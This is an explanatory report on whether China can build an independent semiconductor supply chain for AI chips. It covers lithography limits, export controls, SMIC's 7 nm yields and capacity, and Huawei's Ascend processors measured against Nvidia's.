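# Prospects for an independent Chinese semiconductor supply chain

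## What does it take to make an AI chip, and what would count as independence?

Chips, or semiconductors, are small pieces of silicon that carry billions of electronic switches (transistors) and the wiring between them. AI companies train and run their models on some of the most complex chips made, and no country makes those chips alone. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea do most of the work. "US-led supply chain" is a better term for these firms and their partners than "Western", because so many of their factories are in Asia. China buys from this chain and copies parts of it. Since 2019 the United States and its partners have withheld more and more of it, and the Chinese government is now trying to replace all of it with Chinese machines, materials, software and memory.

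The dates matter for a dispute about AI. One side holds that early or fast AI progress would favour the US-led chain, which already has the factories, while slow progress would give China time to build its own. A timeline here means the date by which transformative AI arrives, which is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Takeoff is the period of accelerating progress once AI does much of AI research, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts.

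### From design file to finished processor

An AI processor begins as a design file. Nvidia, an American company, designs such processors and leaves the manufacturing to others. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to place and check billions of transistors, far too many to arrange by hand. The leading suppliers of this software are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Germany's Siemens. *La frontera que se aleja*, an opinion piece in the Argentine magazine Perfil, put their combined share of the Chinese market at about 80%. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using data from about 2021, gave American firms 52% of the core IP market and Arm, a British firm with a Japanese owner, another 43%. Lin doubted that this lead would be easy to hold, because software and licences are easier to move across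 borders than machines, and China already had a meaningful share of the chip design market.

The physical work starts with quartz. Suppliers purify it, melt it and draw it into cylinders of silicon. They slice these into wafers, the discs on which fabs (chip factories) build chips. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, lead in wafers. Specialist firms meanwhile turn the design into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. In Lin's data, Japan made 53% of advanced photomasks, the United States 40% and Taiwan the rest.

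Wafers and masks meet in the fab, and for nearly all leading AI processors that means a fab of the Taiwanese company TSMC. The fab builds the chip layer by layer, repeating much the same cycle dozens of times:

- Deposition tools lay a thin film on the wafer. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, sold 91% of one major type, the plasma chemical vapour deposition tool.
- A machine known as a track coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the tracks for advanced work.
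- A scanner prints the pattern into the photoresist. This is lithography, and the Dutch firm ASML held about 94% of the market in 2024, according to TrendForce (2025).
- Etching tools carve the printed pattern into the film below. Applied Materials and Lam Research dominate the etching of conducting films, and Tokyo Electron leads in insulating ones. China's AMEC has supplied etchers for TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm lines, though TSMC did not use them for the finest features.
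- Inspection tools look for defects and measure whether each layer sits squarely on the one beneath. The American firm KLA leads here.

The deposition, track and etching shares come from Lin, so they are several years old. Apart from Screen and AMEC, the toolmakers named in this cycle are the five largest in the world. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* put the equipment market at $136.2 billion that year, of which ASML took $27.5 billion, about a fifth.

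A finished processor die needs memory close by. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung control roughly 85% of the HBM market and America's Micron the remaining 15%, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. In the last step, packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a common base that wires them together. Many more companies do ordinary packaging, and China does a good deal of it.

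The supply chain is longer than a list of one company per step suggests, because every toolmaker has its own suppliers. ASML's most advanced machine has more than 100,000 components, of which ASML makes about 15%, and TrendForce counted over 5,150 companies in ASML's supplier network. The optics come from Zeiss, in Germany. A country that wanted to replace this machine would have to replace much of the network too. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) concluded that no country, including the United States, could make leading AI chips from domestic suppliers alone. Rhodium Group's account of 2026 describes the same mutual dependence.

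### How a scanner prints, and how fabs get round its limit

Khan called lithography the main choke point for China, and the optics are the reason. A lithography scanner works like a slide projector, except that it shrinks the picture. According to ASML's *Lithography principles*, light picks up the pattern from the mask, and the optics shrink and focus it onto the light-sensitive wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy.

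Light spreads as it passes through a fine pattern, so below a certain size neighbouring lines blur into one. The Rayleigh criterion gives that size:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

Here CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, from the photoresist to corrections in the mask. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. The two main ways left to print smaller features are to shorten the wavelength and to increase NA.

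Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners of the better sort use light of 193 nm. In air their aperture cannot exceed 1. In 2003 ASML developed immersion lithography, which puts a layer of water between lens and wafer and raises the aperture to 1.35, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nm. Most materials absorb such light, glass lenses included, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors inside a vacuum, and each mirror carries over 100 precisely engineered layers. The aperture is smaller, at 0.33 or, in the newest model, 0.55, but the wavelength is about fourteen times shorter and easily makes up for that. Putting these values into the formula at the limit of k1 gives:

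| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV without water | 193 nm | below 1 | above 48 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 10 nm |
| EUV, newest model | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 6 nm |

Real production runs somewhat above these floors.

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing, or node, with a length such as 7 nm or 5 nm, but the label doesn't measure any single feature. On TSMC's 5 nm node, the tightest metal lines repeat every 28 nm, a distance known as the pitch, so each line and each gap is about 14 nm wide. An EUV scanner can print that in one exposure. An immersion scanner would need a k1 of about 0.10 to do the same, which is well below the physical limit.

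Multipatterning gets around this by splitting one dense layer into several printing and etching steps. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches it, and then prints the lines in between. A more precise version, self-aligned patterning, uses the scanner only for a coarse first set of lines. To reach the 28 nm pitch, the fab first prints sacrificial lines at a pitch of 112 nm, which immersion DUV can easily print. It coats them with a thin film and etches the film away except on the two side walls of each line. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one and halves the pitch to 56 nm. A second round halves it again to 28 nm. Engineers call the two rounds together self-aligned quadruple patterning.

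SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* treats quadruple patterning as roughly the limit of what DUV can do economically. TSMC used it to reach 7 nm without EUV, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, later did the same. SemiAnalysis considers even the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's 5 nm node possible without EUV.

The method is expensive, though. Each round adds deposition and etching steps, the method produces only parallel lines that further exposures must cut to length, and each exposure must align with the last to within a few nanometres. Misplaced patterns lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) judge the approach inefficient, hard to scale and progressively less competitive at 5 nm and below. Their assessment is largely compatible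 with SemiAnalysis's, which mostly describes what a fab can do rather than what it can do at a sensible cost. Immersion DUV has no sharp cut-off at a particular node, because a fab can keep splitting layers into more exposures as long as someone will pay for the extra steps and wasted chips. A government may be willing to pay when a commercial firm would not.

### The export controls, 2019 to 2025

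Governments in the US-led chain have aimed their controls at the steps where they hold the strongest position.

- 2019: The United States put Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, on a trade blacklist known as the Entity List. In the same year the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to deny China ASML's EUV machines, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recounts.
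- October 2022: The United States widened its restrictions from single companies to the Chinese industry as a whole, covering advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands added controls of their own, which cover EUV and some immersion DUV scanners.
- October 2023: A US extension reached an older immersion scanner, ASML's NXT:1980Di. Pan and Cao, in *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China’s weak link*, reported analysts' fears that strict enforcement could slow even China's production of less advanced chips.
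- December 2024: A further US extension cut off sales of HBM.
- May to July 2025: Washington ordered the design software firms to stop selling to China, then reversed the order within weeks as part of a deal over rare earths.

ASML is not known to have ever delivered an EUV machine to China. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML it suspected that one had reached the country. ASML denied this, and Gilli and colleagues note that no supporting evidence has become public.

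The controls on immersion DUV are much looser. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that the bans on advanced DUV tools applied only to particular Chinese chipmakers, so other Chinese companies could still buy them. AEI's *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* likewise describes immersion scanners as legal to sell to most Chinese buyers. China therefore still builds much of its advanced capacity with these imported machines, though it hopes to replace them.

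### Four meanings of independence

People who argue about whether China is close to independence in chips are often arguing about different things. At least four conditions go by that name:

- Self-sufficiency: chips made in China meet a high share of Chinese demand, whoever built the tools.
- Endurance: the fabs that China already has can keep running with no new imports of machines, parts, materials or software, and no visits from foreign service engineers.
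- Expansion: Chinese firms can build new fabs using only Chinese tools.
- Parity: the resulting chips match those of the US-led chain in cost and performance.

A strictly independent supply chain needs both endurance and expansion, but not parity. A high self-sufficiency rate does not prove that a supply chain is independent.

The self-sufficiency rate is nonetheless the figure that governments and banks quote most. Beijing's target was 70% by 2025. *Where has China's push for chip self-reliance taken it?* (Li, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs estimates that domestic suppliers met only about 14% of Chinese demand by value in 2024 and would meet about 37% by 2030. Perfil reports that Morgan Stanley put the rate near 40% by mid-2026 and projected 85% for 2030. Growth alone can hardly explain the gap between these estimates, so the two banks were probably counting different things. Counting units would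 give another figure, but it would reveal very little about AI, because older and simpler types make up nearly 90% of the chips sold worldwide.

The self-sufficiency rate, whichever way it is counted, ignores where the tools came from. A Chinese fab could use ASML scanners, American deposition tools and Japanese tracks, sell everything it makes to Huawei, and have every chip count as Chinese. If Huawei previously bought those chips from Taiwan, the rate would go up, and if the whole country did the same, it could approach 100%. But the fab would still fail the test of expansion if the Dutch government refused to license more scanners, because it would need twice as many to double its output.

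The example is close to the real situation. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, estimate that China has several hundred DUV machines and that these machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. A supply-chain executive said in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* that most of the country's production lines run on ASML or Nikon machines. Khan's paper illustrates how wide the gap between the two tests can be. In 2019 Chinese fabs had reached the 14 nm node with imported equipment, but Khan estimated that without advanced foreign tools they would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best. Chinese toolmakers have improved a good deal since then, so the 90 nm figure is out of date, but the distinction between what Chinese fabs can make with foreign tools and what they can make without them still applies.

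Endurance is harder to judge, because a fab that lost its foreign suppliers would not stop immediately. Scanners need spare parts, recalibration and software support. Rhodium Group expects that without foreign servicing, Chinese fabs' tools would degrade and ultimately fail. For that reason, Fedasiuk and Torres want to restrict servicing, and the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would do so. But Chinese fabs have upgraded their older ASML scanners with reverse-engineered and grey-market components, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* summarises. It is uncertain how many years such measures could keep fabs running under a complete cut-off, and the answer probably differs by type of machine.

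The natural measure for expansion is the share of Chinese tools in Chinese fabs, but this too depends on the method of counting. Jiwei, a Chinese firm that analyses the industry, found that domestic tools made up 35% of the equipment in Chinese fabs by installation but only about 23% of the fabs' spending on new equipment that year (reported in South Korea by 이, 2026, in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). The shares probably differ because Chinese tools are cheaper on average or are used for steps that need less expensive equipment. Rhodium Group's estimate that foreign firms still hold roughly three quarters of the Chinese equipment market fits the lower figure. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* applied the same 35% to purchases, citing China's semiconductor industry association, so the figure calls for some caution when it appears without a definition.

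The government is pushing chipmakers to use more Chinese equipment. Those seeking approval for new capacity must show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese, according to a December 2025 Reuters report reproduced by SoylentNews. One of Reuters' sources said the authorities eventually want 100%. YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, is aiming for 70% but still depends on foreign tools for its advanced products (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

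An average like this can be very misleading, because a fab needs every step in the cycle. A fab that can get 95% of its tools from Chinese suppliers still produces nothing if the other 5% are scanners it can't obtain. According to the industry association, Chinese suppliers won more than 40% of purchases in etching and deposition in 2025 but only 18% in lithography, and most of those lithography tools were for older chips or for packaging. The test of expansion therefore depends almost entirely on the weakest category, and even a mediocre domestic scanner could matter a great deal. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* argues that a fully Chinese DUV machine would protect the country's fabs from later foreign decisions even if its yields were poor. A state-backed company in Shanghai has reportedly begun to manufacture one.

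Parity is the most demanding of the four conditions, and China could have an independent chain for years without it. Rhodium Group estimates that Huawei's flagship AI system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing power. A private company with such a product would struggle against Nvidia in an open market. But Huawei sells at home, where US controls keep out much of the competition and the state supports its suppliers. In an interview for Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint pointed out that Beijing can go on funding its chipmakers without worrying about the return.

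The US-led supply chain is unmatched at the leading edge, but it would also fail the strict test of independence, because chipmaking tools contain rare-earth magnets. China refines nearly all of the dysprosium and terbium that most of these magnets need.

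## What can Chinese fabs make today with imported machines?

With foreign machines, Chinese fabs can make processors about as dense as those on TSMC's 6 nm node, several generations behind the best that TSMC sells. Ball (2025) told a congressional subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* that Huawei and similar companies rely on ASML's immersion DUV machines for every AI chip.

Until recently, Huawei's sales were a poor measure of what these fabs could make, because many of its chips came from Taiwan. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best AI processor of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. In 2024, Huawei evaded export controls by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company. SemiAnalysis estimated the purchase at 2.9 million dies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei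 will use up its foreign stock in 2026, and the current Ascend 950 relies much more heavily on SMIC.

### SMIC's 7 nm family

SMIC shipped its first 7 nm chips, on a process called N+1, in 2022. An improved version, N+2, brought Huawei's own processors back to its high-end phones in 2023. The newest, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 phone processor in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, though observers had speculated for months that the chip might be a 5 nm product.

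The most detailed public measurements come from another teardown of the same chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, found 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million they found on TSMC's 6 nm node. SMIC needed a more difficult process to reach that density. An immersion scanner can print lines at a pitch of about 72 nm in one exposure, and double patterning halves that to about 36 nm. The lowest layer of wiring in N+3 has a pitch of 32.5 nm, just too fine for double patterning, so SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning there. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are just coarse enough for double patterning. The finest wiring on TSMC's 6 nm node has a pitch of around 40 nm, so it doesn't need quadruple patterning.

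Equal density has not made SMIC's chips equally efficient. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin's fastest core with the low-power core in an Apple phone chip, which TSMC makes on a newer node. Apple's core did 20% more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's did on 4.5 watts. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, so it doesn't measure SMIC's process alone. Lee (2026) also reported better density but poor efficiency in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*.

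### What a low yield costs

A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute explain that a fab without EUV must expose each of the dozen or so most critical layers two, three or four times. They estimate that Chinese fabs therefore spend one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC.

The extra exposures also ruin more chips, because each added step can leave a particle or flaw on the wafer. If each lithography step spoiled 1% of the chips, 80 steps would leave 45% of them working and 100 steps only 37%. Alignment gets harder as well. At a pitch of 32.5 nm, a line and the gap beside it are each about 16 nm wide, so a 4 nm misalignment removes a quarter of the gap. Neighbouring wires may then touch, or a vertical connection may miss its wire.

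An Economist article that the Hindustan Times republished in December 2026 gives the industry's estimate of the result: a yield of about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. It does not say for what size of chip. A reasonable choice for an example is the processor die of the Ascend 950, which measures about 400 mm² according to Epoch AI. A standard approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer of diameter d, where each die has area A, is:

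dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer this gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies. No reliable figure for SMIC's wafer price is public, so the table assumes $10,000.

| | Yield of 80% | Yield of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafer | 143 | 143 |
| Working dies | 114 | 57 |
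| Cost per working die | $88 | $175 |
| Cost of the two dies in one Ascend 950 | $175 | $351 |

Halving the yield doubles the cost of each good chip, and SMIC's wafers probably cost more too. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If a similar surcharge applied to 7 nm wafers, a good chip made at half the usual yield would cost almost three times the usual amount.

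Even so, the added cost is small compared with the price of the product. Huawei sells the Ascend 950PR on a card called the Atlas 350, which is reportedly priced at about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Tripling the cost of the two processor dies would add only a few hundred dollars. The lost output is more serious, because every failed die uses up time on a scanner that SMIC may not be able to replace. With half of TSMC's yield and one and a half to two times the scanner hours, SMIC needs three to four times as much immersion-scanner time for each good chip.

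Yield also depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die, so doubling the area squares the yield. A process that yields 40% at 400 mm² would yield only 16% at 800 mm², while one that yields 80% would still yield 64%, so the cost gap between them would grow from twofold to fourfold.

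This is probably why Huawei cut the size of its dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C, which had two, to about 400 mm² in the 950. At the defect rate in the example, the larger die would have a yield of about 22%, and a wafer would give only half as much working silicon as it would with the smaller die. Each processor has somewhat less computing power with the smaller die, but Huawei can make many more of them.

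Huawei also sells chips that fall short of the design. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the Ascend 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. They explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target, so Huawei pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. The Atlas 350 seems to be an example, with 78% of the computing speed that Huawei advertises for the 950PR and 112 GB of memory instead of 128 GB. A strict yield figure therefore overstates the waste, since Huawei sells some of the "failed" dies in cheaper products.

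### How much can SMIC make?

SMIC's total output of advanced wafers is uncertain by a factor of about three. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reported in February 2026 that Nikkei's sources put Chinese production at 7 nm and 5 nm below 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis estimated 45,000 for SMIC by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called these figures conservative. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for everything at 28 nm and below, which would leave much less for 7 nm.

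Some of the disagreement may come from equipment that SMIC owns but cannot yet use. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key machines early and might not be able to put them into production lines in 2026 because it had not yet obtained the supporting equipment. An estimate based on scanner purchases would count capacity that isn't running.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company had no plans for a full international launch of its AI chips because it could not meet Chinese demand. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Tom's Hardware), which reported his remarks, attributes the shortage to SMIC's difficulty in expanding its 7 nm production. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) likewise treats SMIC as a more immediate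 constraint than chip design.

The numbers don't fit this explanation well. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, including just over a million 950s. At two dies per processor and 57 good dies per wafer, the 950s need about 3,100 wafers a month, or under 4,000 after allowing for packaging failures. That is a fifth of even the lowest estimate of capacity. Phones use much of the rest. A Kirin is about 140 mm², so at a 70% yield every ten million made per year would need roughly 2,700 wafers a month, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Other AI chip designers also want some of the capacity. But unless SMIC's yields are far below 40%, Huawei could probably find wafers for more Ascends, and Epoch AI's view that memory is the tighter limit in 2026 looks more plausible.

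SMIC is benefiting from the shortage. It ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). These figures include SMIC's large business in older chips, so they are weak evidence about N+3.

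In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Huawei's partner fabs are at an earlier stage. Tom's Hardware reports that two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, have been building pilot lines. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, may reach the 7 nm class before them. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government ordered it to.

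### Can the same machines print anything finer?

David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers have reached the limit of their present tools. "They are not able to shrink any more," the Economist quotes him as saying. But other reports say China already produces 5 nm chips, or nearly does.

The evidence that Chinese fabs currently make 5 nm chips is weak. Nikkei's estimate combines 7 nm and 5 nm output in one figure, so it doesn't show how much, if any, is 5 nm. Fedasiuk and Torres write that SMIC is developing a 5 nm process. The Kirin 9030 was the obvious candidate for a 5 nm chip on sale, but TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes its process as significantly less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5 nm processes.

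Dai's claim is harder to accept as a prediction. SMIC's last shrink, the recent move from N+2 to N+3, cut the area of a basic logic cell by about 18% without EUV, according to measurements by Ahmad and Wagner. They also sketch a possible next step, N+4, in which SMIC would make the cells shorter, move the transistors' gates slightly closer together and use quadruple patterning for at least one more wiring layer. They calculate that N+4 would fit 138 million transistors per square millimetre, matching TSMC's 5 nm node. A further process, N+5, could reach 164 million if SMIC moved the power wiring to the back of the chip.

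These are calculations from the geometry, and nobody has seen such a chip. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own but expect the whole step to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the last one. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to use N+4, with a density gain of about 20%, and doubts that SMIC can get past a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

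So Dai is probably wrong if he means that no further shrink is possible, but he is close to right in that a further shrink would help little. A 20% gain over several years would not narrow the gap with TSMC, whose 3 nm process is already twice as dense as N+3 and which has denser processes on the way.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack transistors instead of shrinking them. Its LogicFolding technique splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face. For its first folded phone chip, in 2026, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of footprint and 41% less power. Large AI chips are much harder to fold, because both layers have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone die that yields 70%, which means about half of two-layer stacks would work, before any bonding failures. At the same defect density, only about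 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would work. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend AI chip until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser logic in 2028.

### The Ascend line against Nvidia's

AI companies usually compare processors by how many arithmetic operations they can do each second, measured in FLOPS. A petaflop (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion operations per second. The rate depends on the precision of the numbers, and FP4, a format with four bits per number, gives the highest rate. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second, measures how fast the processor can fetch data. The figures below combine Huawei's plans listed by Tom's Hardware in September 2026 with specifications from Epoch AI.

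| Processor | Release | FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | late 2025 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 35 | 22 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | mid-2027 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 28 | 38.4 |

The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as either version of the 950, and Rubin is more than seventeen times as fast. In FP8, a more precise format, the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Under Huawei's plans, the Ascend 970 would match the B300 three years after the B300's release, and the Ascend 980 would still be slower in 2029 than Rubin is in 2026.

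Huawei has brought its next generation of AI accelerators forward by several quarters and doubled the expected FP4 speed of the 960PR, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026). Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, so little of the planned gain can come from improvements at SMIC. Huawei would have to build larger dies or put more of them in each package, and both make a failure more expensive.

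The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, with the B300 having only twice as much as the 950DT. Bandwidth matters because a language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which requires reading its memory over and over. Huawei uses slower memory in the 950PR, which is for processing prompts, and keeps its scarce fast memory for the 950DT. If the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer equal bandwidth for the money.

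Epoch AI compares Huawei's and Nvidia's total output in H100-equivalents, which account for both the number of chips and their speed. One unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Huawei's 1.5 million processors in 2026 come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million from Nvidia's 5.9 million processors.

Comparisons in raw FLOPS can understate the gap between chip generations. Rubin does 2.6 times as many FP4 operations as the B300, but Nvidia claims 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt. Performance should rise by more than FLOPS when the memory and the links between chips also get faster, because the arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said Nvidia delivers three to four times the performance every two years, at a price 50% to 100% higher.

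Software can matter more than either. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced almost five times as much text per processor after a change in the program that ran the model. Nvidia's software is much more mature than Huawei's, so an Ascend chip probably delivers a smaller share of its advertised speed than an Nvidia chip does.

### Joining more chips together

Huawei can compensate for a weak Ascend processor by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 processors in one rack with links so fast that they work almost as a single machine. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascends across 16 racks. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei planned for the end of 2026, joins up to 8,192, and a version with 15,488 is due in 2027.

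A full Atlas 950 would have about 17 times the FP4 speed of one Nvidia rack of B300s. However, a customer with access to Nvidia could match that with 17 racks, about 1,200 processors in all, where Huawei needs 8,192 in 128 racks. The main advantage of Huawei's system is that many more processors share fast links. When data leaves an Nvidia rack, the rate per processor drops to a ninth of the rate inside it.

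More chips need more electricity. Huawei rates the Atlas 350 card at 600 watts, so 8,192 of them would draw nearly 5 megawatts before networking and cooling. Copper cables are enough inside one rack, but links between many racks have to be optical. Those links need more switches and optical modules, which add to the power draw and fail more often. Tom's Hardware expects the new systems to do far less work per watt than Nvidia's.

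The communication delay comes from the layout. In the CloudMatrix 384, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot do this for 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a system. Neighbouring chips have short, direct links. Data for a distant chip passes through several connections shared by thousands of others, and the chip that needs it may sit idle until it arrives. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second for each chip. According to Epoch AI, that probably counts both directions, so a chip can send about 1 terabyte per second into the network. The data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

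The size of this loss depends on the workload. Many recent models contain small sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which process any given piece of text. Engineers can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds less of the model, and the messages between chips are short enough that slower links matter less. A model that keeps moving large amounts of data between distant chips would run badly on the same machine. Huawei has not published the figures needed to measure the loss, such as the data rate between two halves of the system.

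The efficiency of such a system depends partly on software, and Huawei's record there is mixed. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several low-level programs it uses to run its models. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR, call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI, however, considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's and notes that Chinese companies choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

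## How close are China's own lithography machines?

Chinese companies make dry scanners for older chips and have recently started building immersion DUV scanners. Nobody has published evidence that the immersion machines are good enough for a production line. China reportedly also has an EUV prototype that generates light but has not yet made a working chip.

### What makes a scanner hard to copy

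A scanner has to produce light of a precise wavelength, pass it through nearly flawless optics and hold the wafer in exactly the right place. In a DUV scanner, the light comes from a gas laser. An EUV source is much more complicated. A powerful laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns each one into plasma, a gas so hot that it gives off EUV light. The optics are no easier to make. Zeiss told Nikkei that the optical system in ASML's newest EUV machine has around 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce.

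An immersion scanner also has to control the water under its lens. *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* (Raaijmakers, 2026) explains that the wafer moves so fast that air bubbles form in the water and droplets stay behind on the silicon. The first wafers from ASML's immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects, and ASML needed years to get rid of them. One solution was a curtain of carbon dioxide that keeps the water in place. ASML patented many of these solutions, so anyone can read them. A Chinese company that copied them could not sell its machines abroad, but at present it only needs customers in China.

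Lithography machines are harder to build because they have to work so fast. Nikon's NSR-S635E, an immersion scanner for advanced chips, prints more than 275 wafers an hour with 96 exposures on each, or about seven exposures a second. For each exposure, the stage has to accelerate the wafer, move it smoothly under the light, then brake and reverse direction. The mask moves the opposite way four times as fast, because the optics shrink its image to a quarter of the size. In ASML's newest EUV machine, the stage keeps the wafer within a nanometre of its target and checks the position 20,000 times a second.

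Overlay is how accurately a scanner prints one layer on top of the last. ASML's NXT:1950i, an immersion model from around 2010, had an overlay error of 3 nm and printed 175 wafers an hour. A decade of improvements brought these figures to 1.4 nm and 275 wafers, according to an earlier article by Raaijmakers. An ASML engineer quoted by Raaijmakers said that raising throughput is easy if the customer accepts worse overlay and focus, which no customer does. The light also causes errors by heating the lens and the mask. Software in ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:2150i corrects for this while the machine is running.

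Even within ASML's network of suppliers, nobody knows how to do all of this. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei that the people who work on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. China has recruited many former ASML engineers, but each of them probably knows only one part of the machine well.

### SMEE's dry scanners

Lithography machines come in several types, and shorter wavelengths are harder to work with. China's progress roughly follows that order.

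| Type | Wavelength | Chinese progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | About 500 machines installed, according to their maker |
| KrF (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm | In mass production at Chinese fabs, according to SMEE |
| Dry ArF (argon fluoride laser) | 193 nm | A machine for 90 nm chips is on sale |
| Immersion ArF | 193 nm | About five machines planned for 2026, for testing |
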